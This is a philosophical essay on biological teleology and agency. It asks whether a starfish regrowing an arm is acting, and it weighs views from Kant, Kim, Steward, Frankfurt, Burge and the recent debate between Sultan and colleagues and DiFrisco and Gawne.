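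A watch meets only half of this description. Each gear is there for the sake of the whole, and one gear moves another. But no gear produces another, and a watch doesn't replace a missing gear. The interdependence of its parts therefore points to a watchmaker outside it, whereas an organism's parts produce and maintain each other.

Kant thought that biologists should look for mechanical explanations of everything, but that they would never fully explain an organism this way. He thought it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass. These two claims seem to conflict, but Kant treated both as rules for inquiry, not as knowledge of how nature really is, so he didn't conclude that purposes are at work in nature. On this view, a biologist should study a starfish as though its parts were there for the sake of the whole, because that is how she will find out what they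 do.

This lets someone use a sentence containing "in order to restore its form" to guide research without asserting that the growth has that purpose. She can ask which signals would have to exist if the growth were for a complete arm. But then she isn't asserting what the sentence means. She and a colleague who does assert it could agree on every fact about cells, so their disagreement would be about how much we can know.

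Kant was cautious partly because he thought mechanical laws can't single out the proper result of development. The same laws produce normal and malformed chicks, and they don't determine which the egg was supposed to produce. That seems right, and it's one reason later writers used selection to explain the difference. Kant's pessimism about explaining grass is harder to defend now. The philosopher Denis Walsh thinks that research on self-organisation lets biologists study the purposiveness of organisms as a natural phenomenon, rather than treat it as merely a way of looking at them. But if mechanical explanation succeeds where Kant thought it must fail, we may instead have less need for purposes than he supposed.

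### If the parts' causes are enough

Suppose biologists eventually trace every cell division in a regrowing arm to its causes. A philosopher might then argue as follows.

1. Every step in the regrowth, such as a cell dividing or moving, has a sufficient cause among earlier events in the starfish's parts and their surroundings.
2. The regrowth consists of those steps.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing separate from that cause also brings it about, except in rare cases such as two fatal bullets striking at once.
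4. The whole starfish is something separate from the events in its parts.
5. Therefore, the whole starfish does not bring about the regrowth.

This adapts an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. In *Action as Downward Causation*, Steward (2017) describes Kim's central question roughly as follows: if a feature of a whole arises from lower-level conditions, why can't those conditions cause everything we say the feature causes?

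The argument casts doubt on the claim that the starfish grows the arm, if growing an arm means bringing it about. It doesn't affect the claim that the arm is growing for the sake of a complete starfish, because that isn't a claim about what the whole causes. Someone who assigns causes to the parts and ends to the whole can accept the conclusion, but would then have to accept that the cells are the minimal agents and the starfish is what their activity is for.

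One reason to doubt the argument is that it applies to the cells as well as the starfish, because cells also have parts. If the cells' activity leaves the starfish nothing to do, then the molecules' activity leaves the cells nothing to do, and "the cells are growing the arm" is no better than "the starfish is growing the arm".

Premise 4 is also doubtful. A crowd blocks a street because its members are standing there, and we don't ask which of them, the crowd or the members, is really blocking it. If a starfish simply is its parts, suitably arranged, there is no separate cause to exclude. But this makes it too easy for the whole to be a cause. The patient would cause whatever his cells cause, including the tumour. To distinguish the starfish's new arm from the patient's tumour, we need some way in which the whole matters beyond being made of the parts that produce the effect.

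### Two explanations of one process

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, argues that a goal and a mechanism explain different things about the same event. A mechanism explains why the event happened when it might not have happened at all. A goal explains why this event happened and not some other. Two conditionals bring out the difference:

- If reaching the goal had required different means, the system would have used those means.
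- If the system had had a different goal, it would have used different means.

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left because of events in its nerves and muscles. But if the gazelle had jumped right, the cheetah would have turned right, and we can't learn this from a description of the nerve signals that occurred. Fulda thinks the goal *requires* the means in the circumstances, and that this relation isn't causal at all. On this view, the requirement is also why we can call a response wrong.

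Some of the best evidence for the first conditional comes from regeneration. In a newt embryo, the edge of the iris plays no part in forming the lens. Russell recounts how Colucci and Wolff found in the 1890s that if an adult newt loses its lens, cells at the upper edge of the iris lose their pigment, multiply and form a new one. So the newt reaches the same result from different cells. Russell also quotes the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who wrote that a wound closes partly because the tissue underneath contracts and partly because skin cells spread over it. Carrel claimed that if one process is blocked, the other speeds up and the wound heals along exactly the same curve. An exact match seems a little too neat to accept from his 1936 book alone, but some compensation between the two processes would be enough for Fulda's purposes.

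Fulda's reply gives the whole a place in an *explanation* without making it a further cause, so it doesn't need to reject any of the premises. Premise 3 rules out a second cause, and a goal that requires a response isn't a second cause. This is a more precise version of Aristotle's remark that one thing can have several causes in different ways, as both the sculptor and the bronze are causes of a statue.

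But even a marble in a bowl satisfies these conditionals, since it would have rolled left if the bottom had been to its left. Fulda can reply that the marble, unlike the cheetah, has no repertoire of responses and no opportunities to respond to. But his notions of goals, repertoires and opportunities all depend on one another, and he accepts that this is circular. His account therefore offers no independent test to someone who doubts that starfish have goals.

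He argues in defence that useful scientific concepts often work this way. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists describe how they flow in terms of viscosity, density and surface tension, without defining these by the behaviour of particular molecules. The comparison seems fair up to a point, but anyone with the right instrument can measure a liquid's viscosity before deciding what theory to believe, and it would help to be able to measure goals in a similar way.

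### Causes from the whole to its parts

Steward argues not just for a second explanation but for *downward causation*, the influence of a whole on its own parts, and she regards action as a special form of it. Like Alvarez and Hyman, she starts with a person raising an arm and the brain events that come first. If the person causes those events, she must do so by means of still earlier events in her brain, and so on. An immaterial self could start the series, but Steward rejects this. The alternative is that the person's activity consists of activity in her parts, and then it is hard to see what is left for the person herself to do.

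Steward argues that we should look for the person's contribution in the control that the whole has over the brain events, rather than in something that comes before them. Her first example, taken from the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry, is a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel's shape determines where each of its molecules goes, even though the wheel consists only of molecules. Kim would attribute this effect to the molecules and their bonds, because they produce the shape. Steward answers that molecules don't spontaneously form wheels. A wheelwright had to bring the right materials and tools together, and we can't explain that coincidence by describing only molecules.

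That answer explains how the wheel came to exist, but Kim asked what moves its molecules once it exists. The wheelwright also consists of molecules, so the same question arises about him. Steward's other example has no craftsman. Waves dash a fallen boulder against a cliff for years, and how the boulder wears down depends on its overall shape and the shape of the rocks it hits. She admits that this is downward causation only in a thin sense and would be compatible with determinism. It may amount only to the fact that the useful laws here are about boulders.

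She thinks organisms provide a stronger case. Cells belong to tissues, tissues to organs and organs to larger systems, and at each level the larger unit constrains what happens in the smaller ones. To explain why certain processes occur together in a cell, we have to mention what the tissue and the animal need. The top level involves a kind of control that habit and instinct can't supply. A swimmer's strokes may be automatic, but she has to decide whether to overtake someone, stop to greet a friend or get out because of a fire alarm.

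Regrowth involves no such decisions, so it isn't an action in Steward's sense, but it might still involve the weaker kind of control. In Lawrence and Pomory's starfish, the shortest stumps grew fastest. Suppose two similar cells divide at different rates because one is in a short stump and the other in a long one. Then the amount of arm missing makes a difference to what the cells do. This is a causal claim, and an experimenter could test it by changing the length of the stump and leaving the cell alone.

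Kim could reply that the missing length affects the cell only through signals from neighbouring cells, so the influence still passes from part to part. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the length irrelevant. A different objection to treating the *starfish* as the cause is harder to answer. The control is probably local, as Lawrence and Pomory concluded, so the larger thing that affects the cells may be the stump.

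### Parts that maintain one another

The modern successor to Kant's tree is *organisational closure*. Fulda attributes the fullest version to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who call a part a constraint if it channels the flow of matter and energy through a system. A cell's membrane, for example, keeps the cell's enzymes together, and the enzymes help to make the membrane's material. A system is closed when its constraints depend on one another for their continued existence and so maintain the whole. It is still open to its surroundings, because it needs a constant supply of food and energy.

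On this view, the goal of each part's activity is to maintain the organisation that the part depends on. Today's heartbeats supply blood to the heart muscle, which produces tomorrow's heartbeats, so nothing has to act backwards in time. The account is meant to distinguish living cells from flames and hurricanes, which keep themselves going in a simpler way, and from machines, whose goals come from their designers. It would also help with the tumour, which depends on the patient's body but does nothing to maintain it.

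Regrowth is a difficult case for closure. Fulda objects that closure ties goals too closely to survival, since an animal can fail to catch an insect, or fail to lower its temperature slightly, and go on living. A starfish can also live with four arms, so if the goals of its parts are whatever its existence depends on, restoring the fifth arm isn't one of them. Defenders could say that an activity needs only to *contribute* to maintaining the organisation, and a fifth arm presumably helps the animal to walk and feed. But then the goal is to keep the starfish alive, and the complete form matters only as a means.

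Closure, unlike Fulda's own reply, does involve causes. Breaking one link in the loop has effects all the way round. But each link runs from one part to another, so the loop doesn't add a cause that premise 3 would exclude. It does add a reason to group certain parts together and to call their joint survival good for something.

In *Organic Powers*, Tugby (2020) discusses the philosopher David Oderberg's view that living things are capable of *immanent* causation, which begins and ends in the agent and is for the agent's sake. *Transient* causation passes from one thing to another. A starfish regrowing an arm looks like a clear example of immanent causation, since the process begins and ends in the starfish. But Tugby points out that the parts of an organism also act on each other transiently, as the digestive organs do. So whether the same events are immanent or transient depends on whether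 we look at the animal or its cells.

That fits the division between parts and whole, but it also shows how much depends on the last condition, "for the sake of the agent". Tugby notes that the philosopher David Armstrong counts the decay of a radioactive atom as immanent causation because nothing outside the atom seems to trigger it, yet nobody thinks that the atom decays for its own good. We need some idea of what it is for an organism to flourish before we can tell the two cases apart, and Tugby is open to the possibility that there is no sharp boundary.

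### Direction from a larger structure

Aristotle, Kant and the defenders of closure all look for purposes inside the organism. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, think this was a mistake. On their *field theory*, a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger structure around it, which they call a field. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient spreading from its food, and a torpedo follows the sound of a ship. The turtle that comes ashore to lay her eggs would be another example, since some sea turtles find the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field.

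The theory depends on separating *guidance* from *mechanism*. A young sunflower turns to follow the sun. Genes and cells inside the plant produce the turning, but they don't contain the information about where the sun is. Sunflowers kept in a greenhouse with a fixed light stop moving from east to west.

Babcock and McShea apply this to development, where an inner program seems most plausible. Genes sit inside individual cells, and Babcock and McShea argue that no single cell contains a map of the whole body. If genes alone guided development, each cell would need complete instructions about where to go and when, and a single error could ruin the embryo. They compare this to a self-driving car with no map or satellite navigation, whose every turn has been programmed in advance for every possible journey. Instead, chemical and electrical patterns that extend across many cells guide development.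 In sea urchins, for example, one such pattern seems to lead the cells that form the skeleton to their places.

These patterns are outside the cells but inside the embryo, so the direction seems to be internal after all. Babcock and McShea reply that natural selection shaped the patterns, so the ultimate guidance comes from the species' surroundings. But this changes the subject, because the sun guides a sunflower now, whereas selection explains why today's starfish have these patterns. A starfish in a laboratory tank can regrow an arm far from the predators and food that shaped its ancestors, and what directs its cells as it does so is inside the animal.

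Field theory provides an ordinary cause that experimenters can measure and alter, and the theory is compatible with premise 1. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, describe a helium balloon drifting around a room. Each atom can move anywhere inside the balloon but goes wherever the balloon goes. Even if physical laws fix every collision, as they suppose, the balloon still determines roughly where its atoms are. The example resembles Sperry's wheel, except that the balloon's atoms have more room to move.

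In field theory, though, it is the cells in the starfish's stump that are goal-directed, and the field directs them. The field may cover the stump or the whole animal, but it is neither the animal nor a future complete arm. So the theory supports the idea that something larger than a cell guides the cell, but it doesn't show that the starfish guides anything.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

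Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Russell describes T. H. Morgan's early finding that even a planarian shrunken by long starvation can do this when cut in two. Each half uses up its own depleted tissue to form a complete but tiny worm. If regrowth has an end here, it is a certain arrangement of parts rather than a certain size.

A piece from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, but later experiments changed this arrangement. In 2017, Fallon Durant, Michael Levin and colleagues reported keeping such pieces for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into worms that looked normal.

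The researchers then cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water. About a quarter of the new pieces grew a second head, the same proportion as before, so the chemical had affected these worms too. Their anatomy and the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail had looked normal, but the pattern of voltage across their cells was different. Changing that pattern again could restore normal regrowth. Worms that already had two heads also tended to produce two-headed worms when cut in plain water.

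So a lasting state of the tissue that can't be seen in the worm's form affects what later pieces grow into. The treatment didn't change the worm's DNA, which fits poorly with Mayr's idea that a program in the DNA contains the blueprint of the goal. The result fits Babcock and McShea's view much better, since the voltage pattern extends over many cells and changing it changes what they build.

It is less clear whether the worm has stored a *target*. A light switch left on affects what happens when the power returns, but it doesn't contain a picture of a lit room. To call the voltage pattern a target, we would want evidence that the tissue compares its present form with the pattern and corrects the difference. One test would be to damage a half-grown second head and see whether the worm repairs it and then stops. The proportions are also odd for a stored plan, which would presumably give the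 same result nearly every time, whether it was for one head or two. The normal-looking worms behave more like something balanced between two outcomes. Levin interprets the results in terms of memories and goals, which raises the separate question of when it is useful to treat a system that way.

If there is a stored target, it can conflict with the purpose that selection provides. Growing a head in place of a tail did not help ancestral flatworms leave more offspring. On the selected-effect account, then, a worm that grows a second head has failed to do what regrowth is for, though it may have fully succeeded on the stored-target account. The principle that the end belongs to the whole doesn't settle which account is right, because "the whole" could mean either the normal form of the species or the form that this worm's tissue tends to produce.

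### An arm that grows a starfish

In most starfish, an arm that comes off without any of the central disc eventually dies. In *Linckia* and a few of its relatives, a severed arm can grow a new disc, a mouth and a full set of arms. For a while it looks like a comet, with one long arm and several tiny ones. The animal that lost the arm can also grow a replacement, so one starfish becomes two. Some species of *Linckia* reproduce this way, shedding arms without being injured.

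"The starfish is growing a new arm" still describes the animal that kept the disc well enough. The severed arm is harder to describe. At first it seems natural to say *the arm* is growing a starfish. Some months later, we would say a small starfish is growing four arms. The cells have been doing much the same thing throughout, but we have changed the subject of the sentence.

One could say that the arm was already a starfish when it came off. It has no mouth but keeps itself alive on stored food, so a defender of closure might well count it as an organism from the start. But then being a whole starfish doesn't require a starfish's form, and "restore its form" is misleading, because *this* starfish never had five arms and is growing the form of the animal it came from.

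Or one could say that the arm becomes a starfish only later, perhaps once it has a disc and a mouth. Then the growth began before there was a whole starfish to do it, so the whole can't have caused the first steps, by downward causation or in any other way. It could still have been their end, since an end doesn't have to exist yet.

An even more extreme case makes this second description harder to avoid. Russell reports that when experimenters squeezed living sponges through fine silk to separate their cells, the cells gathered into clumps and rebuilt small sponges. The main internal chambers and canals formed within five or six days, and the opening through which a sponge expels water appeared by the end of the third week. As he notes, a sponge is closer to a colony of cells than most animals are, so we might expect its cells to be unusually independent. Still, the loose cells were not yet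 a sponge when the rebuilding began.

In the ordinary case, the starfish exists throughout regrowth, so it can always be the subject of the verb. The case of *Linckia* suggests that this may depend on which piece kept the disc, and that it is weak evidence about what controls the growth.

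## What agency requires beyond pursuing an end

A mechanism inside an animal can steer a process towards an end without any help from the animal. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to suit the new level, and they would widen further if it got darker. The movement is purposive, but the person isn't guiding it and may not know it is happening. Harry Frankfurt used this example in *The Problem of Action* (1978) to argue that a purposive movement is an action only if the creature itself, and not merely some mechanism inside it, guides the movement.

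Frankfurt's other example is a spider walking along the ground. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move as before, but the spider no longer moves them. Dretske's criterion gives the right result here, since the boy is now the last cause before the movement. It gives the wrong result for the pupils, because the last cause of their widening is inside the person, so the criterion counts it as something she does. Frankfurt therefore requires more than minimal agency, but much less than intentions. He thought that spiders guide their own movements, and therefore that we can't explain guidance with concepts that apply only to people.

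Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and leave the controls alone. According to Frankfurt, she is still guiding the car because she is ready and able to correct it. But the mechanism that controls her pupils is also ready to make corrections. The difference must be whether the creature or a part of it is ready, and Frankfurt says little about how to tell.

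### One starfish, two processes

An overturned starfish rights itself by twisting the tips of its arms until some of the tube feet touch the ground and grip. Usually two or three neighbouring arms take hold and walk back under the body, the others let go, and the animal turns a slow somersault. Letting go matters because five arms that all held on would pull against each other.

In the early 1880s, George Romanes and James Ewart reported that a severed starfish arm can right itself about as quickly as a whole starfish can. But when they cut the nerve ring that joins the arms of a whole animal, the arms stopped working together. The ring therefore lets the five arms coordinate to turn the animal over. If "the starfish guides the movement" means anything definite for an animal without a brain, it presumably means something like this coordination. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll doubted that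 sea urchins, which are related to starfish, have even this much coordination, and remarked that their legs move them, whereas a running dog moves its legs.

Growing an arm probably involves less of this coordination, since Lawrence and Pomory's results suggested local control. Regrowth does draw on food and nerves from the rest of the body, but so does digestion, and Frankfurt considered a spider's digestion purposive but did not count it as something the spider guides.

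Guidance must involve more than coordination across the body, however. A light shone into one eye narrows both pupils, because the signal passes through the brainstem, yet the person doesn't guide the narrowing. Righting is sensitive to the rest of what the animal is doing, in a way that pupils mostly aren't. A starfish stops trying to turn over if it gets something to cling to. The zoologist H. S. Jennings reported in 1907 that he had trained a starfish to right itself with particular arms by repeatedly restraining the others. Pupils have some of this sensitivity too, since they widen with excitement as well as in the dark. So righting looks like something the starfish guides, and regrowth looks more like digestion, but the difference is one of degree.

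### Behaviour of the whole organism

Persistence and plasticity don't distinguish agents from other systems that pursue an end. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a dung beetle, which gets away from a pile of dung wherever it starts, and goes round obstacles even if that takes it briefly back towards the pile. A regrowing arm also achieves its end from different starting points. But the whole beetle walks away, and the philosopher Tyler Burge thought this was what mattered. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), he describes primitive agency as coordinated, functioning behaviour by a whole organism, which comes from its central capacities for behaviour and not purely from its subsystems.

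Burge's condition doesn't require perception or any representation of a goal. Fulda cites him to support treating biological agency as a theoretical concept rather than an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by the word. So even if we hesitate to call some of Burge's agents "agents", that isn't an objection to his view.

The starfish righting itself meets Burge's condition if its nerve ring counts as central. The regrowing arm fails, because growth at a stump isn't behaviour by the whole animal. A paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating its many hair-like cilia together, passes, and Burge uses it as an example. A thermostat fails because it isn't an organism. If the condition were about whole systems instead, it would be hard to say why the thermostat fails, since it has only one capacity for behaviour and so nothing it does comes from a *mere* subsystem.

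Sneezing is probably the most difficult case for Burge. A sneeze is useful because it clears the nose, and the brainstem coordinates the chest, throat and face to produce it. Yet a sneeze seems to be something that happens to a person. Burge could reply that it comes from a subsystem, the sneezing reflex, and not from her central capacities. That is plausible for a person, who can use other capacities to stifle a sneeze. But a paramecium's swimming may consist entirely of reflexes. We would then have to say that a reflex movement can be agency in a paramecium but not in us.

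### The power to settle what happens

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward requires an agent to *settle* what its body does. For example, getting out of the pool and staying in must both be possible for a swimmer until one of them happens, and the swimmer must determine which happens. Steward also requires an agent to have some kind of subjective point of view, and to be properly describable as wanting or trying.

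Regrowth fails this test because it isn't up to the starfish whether the stump grows. A thermostat also fails, because the dial setting and the room temperature determine when the heating comes on. Righting is a doubtful case. Different arms may lead on different occasions, but perhaps only because their tube feet touched the ground first.

Single cells presumably aren't agents because they lack a point of view, although one of them comes surprisingly close to meeting the openness requirement. Fulda mentions *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism that has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena confirmed this in 2019 by releasing plastic beads near its mouth. The cell bends away, changes the beat of its cilia, contracts, or lets go of its perch and swims off. Its choice between contracting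 and letting go was consistent with a fair coin toss. If that choice really is random, the matter stays open until the cell does one or the other. But it would be odd to say that the cell has *settled* it, so openness alone is not enough for agency.

Steward's condition may not be necessary either. Suppose that physics is deterministic, so that the state of the world a century ago already fixed that a certain woman would make tea this morning. Then nothing was open when she filled the kettle, and by Steward's condition she didn't act. Steward accepts that agency and determinism are incompatible, and she takes the existence of agents as a reason to reject determinism. That is a strong conclusion about physics to draw from everyday actions like making tea. Most people would surely still say that the woman made the tea, whatever physicists discovered.

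Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, also want some openness at small scales, but only as one of eight criteria, each of which a system can meet to varying degrees. They distinguish three ways to argue that an organism never causes what it does. The cause might instead be its molecules (Kim's worry), a single part of the organism, or its surroundings.

One answer to the argument about surroundings is that organisms start much of their activity themselves. Nerve circuits generate the rhythms of walking and swimming spontaneously, and in brain scans the activity specific to a task is typically only 1 or 2 per cent of the background activity in the same areas. This is a real difference between an animal and a simple thermostat, which does nothing until the room temperature changes.

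The worry about the starfish is that the stump does everything. Potter and Mitchell reply that an organism is a pattern of processes that maintain one another while its material is replaced, and that we can't isolate the cause in a few elements of such a pattern. But the pupil reflex also belongs to such a pattern. Their reply therefore gives us a reason to doubt that any part of an animal works alone, but no way to distinguish what the animal does from what its parts do, which was Frankfurt's problem.

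### Norms of the system's own

A thermostat that lets the room freeze has failed only by the householder's standard, since the failure isn't bad for the thermostat itself. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires agents to have standards of their own, and it sets three conditions. An agent must have *individuality*, meaning that its own activity, not an observer's choice, separates it from its surroundings. Its relation to those surroundings must show *asymmetry*, meaning that the agent at least sometimes regulates their interaction and doesn't only undergo it. This regulation must be subject to *norms* that arise from the agent's own organisation, so that it can go well or badly for the agent.

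According to *Interrogating artificial agency*, biologically inspired definitions of this kind rest on the idea that a living system's goals are its own because they come from what it needs to stay alive. The usual example is a single cell, such as the bacterium described in *The Problem of Meaning*, which swims towards compounds it can use in its metabolism and away from ones that interfere with it. The compounds are good or bad *for the bacterium*, whether or not anyone is watching, so the bacterium meets these definitions.

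The thermostat does not qualify as an agent, because its makers and users set its standard. Counting it as an individual is also hard, because nothing about the device determines whether the radiator is part of it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that if we call every stable system an agent, we lose the distinction between norms that a system's own organisation generates and goals that someone assigns to it. Fulda likewise counts thermostats and guided missiles as purposive but not as agents, because their goals come from their design.

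Strictly, a starfish regrowing an arm does not meet these conditions, because they concern what a system does to its surroundings. This holds even though the new arm may well be good for the starfish by the starfish's own standard. *Pregnant Agencies* distinguishes an organism that adapts by changing itself from an agent, which also regulates its interaction with its environment. Regrowing an arm is a change to the starfish itself, whereas a starfish that rights itself meets the conditions because it changes its relation to the sea floor.

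If an agent's norms come from maintaining itself, some animals put great effort into things that are bad for them. Male *Antechinus*, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, suffer liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. By the standard of self-maintenance, the mating male is failing badly, and it is unclear why his behaviour should count as agency at all. A defender of this standard could add reproduction to the norms. But reproduction doesn't maintain the male's own organisation, and the obvious reason for adding it is that natural selection favours it, which isn't a standard that comes from the individual.

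Stankozi suggests in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency* that these conditions give such different results because people who start from human beings tend to set a very high bar for agency, while those who start from bacteria tend to set a low one. Steward's condition illustrates the first tendency. Fulda illustrates the second when he finds agency even in the folding of a protein, which settles into shapes that take little energy to maintain. This seems much like a marble settling in a bowl, although Fulda could answer that the cell needs the protein to fold properly, while the marble's resting place serves no purpose.

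### Agency in every living thing

The broadest definitions come from biologists and philosophers who think agency is a mark of life. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021), in *Bridging the explanatory gaps*, define it as a system's capacity "to participate in its own persistence, maintenance, and function" by adjusting its structures and activities to the conditions it meets. They add that agency implies neither consciousness nor intention. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* similarly defines agency to include everything an organism does autonomously to maintain its life functions. A starfish regrowing an arm is an agent by these definitions, and so is each of its cells.

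Sultan and colleagues think that attention to agency can help fill three gaps left by research focused on genes. The first is how organisms develop their traits. In one study of body weight, 115 places in the human genome together accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation among adults, and an analysis of 700,000 people raised this only to 6 per cent. The second is inheritance. When genetically identical *Polygonum* plants grew in dry soil, the offspring of drought-stressed parents developed larger and faster-growing roots than the offspring of well-watered parents. The third is the origin of complex new traits, such as wings. Their example is *Polypterus*, a fish that can breathe air. If it grows up on land, its gait, posture and skeleton change in ways that resemble the fossil record of the first animals to leave the water.

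The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne attacked the paper on his website, Why Evolution Is True, in *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024). He thinks the paper redescribes what biologists have long called a *norm of reaction*, the range of forms or behaviours that one set of genes produces in different conditions. Cats grow thicker fur in winter because selection favoured genes that respond to cold in this way, and he thinks that saying the cat has agency adds nothing. Okasha makes a milder version of this complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026), where he says that "agency" is very often just a fancy synonym for such flexibility.

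Coyne also disputes the gaps. Comparisons between relatives suggest that genes account for 40 to 70 per cent of the variation in body weight. If so, the known 6 per cent is about a twelfth to a seventh of the genetic contribution. He expects much of the rest to come from genes with effects too small, or variants too rare, for the studies to detect. He says larger samples have almost closed the gap for height. He concedes that the *Polygonum* result "looks like agency" but regards such cases as exceptional.

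### Either adaptation or psychology

The most thorough critique is by DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*. They reject the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection explain. They argue that there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. The biological kind is adaptation, which past selection explains. The cognitive kind depends on mental representations of goals, which only some animals have. Once we separate these, they say, nothing that yeasts, ferns and mammals share is left for "agency" to describe.

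DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour can be goal-directed even when it harms an animal's chances of reproducing. For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the shiny surface for water. In DiFrisco and Gawne's view, the insects are goal-directed only because laying eggs on shiny, level surfaces used to work. This view resembles Wright's account of purpose, and it explains the insects' behaviour well.

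The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that although natural selection produces goal-directedness, it doesn't explain how goal-directedness works. An explanation of vision, similarly, has to include optics and nerves as well as natural selection. Knowing that foxes have adapted to chase hares isn't enough to predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or which way the hare will turn. Whether the fox chases the hare depends on how hungry it is, what the ground is like and whether it has young to look after. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine such considerations and set priorities among their goals.

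Ball is right that goal-directedness can't simply be adaptation, since antlers are an adaptation and have no goal. DiFrisco and Gawne can accept this, because they allow for selection together with feedback mechanisms in the animal, and antlers don't correct errors. So Ball and his opponents agree more than either side suggests. Both think that selection built mechanisms that steer animals towards certain results, and that biologists should find out how those mechanisms work.

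They still disagree about whether an organism can have goals that selection didn't give it. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable, except for "cognitive subjects that can report on their own mental states". This seems too strict. A rat can't report its mental states, but Dickinson's test can distinguish pressing a lever for the food from pressing it only out of habit. Someone would have to invent a similar test for a starfish or a bacterium. That may be impossible, but not because these organisms can't report their mental states.

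### "Because of its agency"

DiFrisco and Gawne regard it as useless to explain why a wound healed by saying that the organism has agency and was pursuing the goal of healing. Nobody can add or remove agency to see what difference it makes to the wound. We infer the supposed goal from what happened, so we can't use it to predict when healing will go wrong, as when a tumour forms. With an account of the signals that start clotting, inflammation and cell division, an experimenter can at least know where to intervene.

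Ball replies that they have misunderstood the concept of agency, which names a phenomenon that accounts of signals and cells should explain and doesn't compete with those accounts. Similarly, "photosynthesis" doesn't compete with a description of how molecules absorb light and split water, nor does "melting" compete with one of breaking hydrogen bonds. Biologists still use those words even though they can explain the processes in detail.

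The comparison supports using the word "agency". But a botanist can find out whether a leaf is photosynthesising by measuring the gases it takes in and gives off, while biologists have no agreed measurement of agency. Ball claims only that it seems possible to develop one. Potter told Quanta Magazine that finding ways to measure agency's different dimensions would be the main route to making it a scientific concept, and Mitchell called the question of what we gain from the concept "a really key question".

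Ball's defence also fits awkwardly with Sultan and colleagues' paper. If agency needs explaining, as he says, pointing to it can't by itself fill a gap in explanation. Sultan says that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood her group's proposal, and that there is nothing "spooky" in it, only the physical results of natural processes. On a charitable reading, her group wants biologists to study how organisms respond to their conditions, and expects these responses, not agency in general, to fill the gaps. That would be sensible advice about where to look, but it wouldn't yet explain body weight or roots.

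"Because of its agency" can still be an informative answer. If someone asks why a starfish is the right way up again, "it turned itself over" rules out a wave or a diver, though it doesn't explain what the tube feet or nerves did. But an answer like this only excludes outside causes, and minimal agency is enough for that.

### What the word brings with it

DiFrisco and Gawne's other main charge is that "agency" brings in psychology under another name. They ask what it could mean for an organism to participate in its own development. We know what it means for a patient to participate in her treatment, because the treatment is separate from her and she could leave it all to the doctors. But an organism's development isn't separate from the organism, so it is hard to see what it would mean for the organism not to participate.

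They similarly argue that switching between patterns of activity isn't enough for choice. The gut bacterium *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. We can call this a decision, but certain chemical mixtures, and liquids heated from below, also switch according to their internal state and surroundings. If switching were enough, they would be choosing too. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that nothing goes well or badly for a pan of liquid, but that reply relies on norms rather than on switching.

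Sultan replies that her definition excludes conscious desire and intention. An author can define a word as she likes, but readers may still hear the old meaning, just as people hear an intention in "What he did was grow a beard". The defenders don't always discourage this reading. Mitchell describes agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and Potter, in his doctoral thesis, describes it as choosing and controlling one's actions for purposes or reasons of one's own. There are reasons why a bacterium swims where it does, but it isn't obvious that the bacterium has reasons of its own.

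Ball calls the restriction of "agency" to psychology an arbitrary prohibition, because many researchers already use definitions that don't involve conscious deliberation. DiFrisco and Gawne worry that such definitions make it too easy to claim that agency evolved gradually from bacteria to humans. They point out that the wingless ancestors of birds did not fly to a lesser degree. That is a fair warning, but the two sides disagree partly about whether agency is all-or-nothing, like flight, or a matter of degree, like body size.

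Ball agrees that some discussions of agency go too far, particularly about development and evolution, and he thinks Potter and Mitchell argue this well in a 2025 book chapter. Regrowing an arm is part of the starfish's development, so some people who defend the agency of organisms against DiFrisco and Gawne may be unwilling to count it as agency, although Sultan and colleagues' definition does.

### Words and experiments

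Coyne and Sultan could agree that the parent plants' exposure to drought affected the roots of *Polygonum* seedlings, and expect the same result from the next batch of seeds. If they still disagreed about whether the plants had shown agency, their disagreement would be about the meaning of a word. Much of the dispute over regrowth is also about meaning. Regrowth counts as agency under Sultan and colleagues' definition but not under Burge's, and measuring a stump could not show that either definition is wrong.

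Body weight is different because the two sides expect different discoveries about it. If better genetic studies find most of the missing variation, the earlier data were incomplete. If much of the variation turns out to depend on how bodies respond to diet or to their parents' circumstances, Sultan and colleagues were right to study those responses. Either discovery would be important to medicine, but it wouldn't settle whether to call the responses agency.

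Experiments can also help show whether a *whole* animal controls a process. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that we can't test this, because nobody can alter a whole organism without altering its parts. Cutting a starfish's nerve ring does alter a part, but it leaves the arms intact and changes how they work together, which is what matters for Frankfurt and Burge. Researchers could test growth in a similar way by removing one arm from some starfish and two from others, and giving them all plenty of food. If each stump grew at the same rate in both groups, that would support local control. If the stumps grew more slowly on the starfish that had lost two arms, something outside the stump would probably be involved, though it might only be a limit on how fast the animal can digest.

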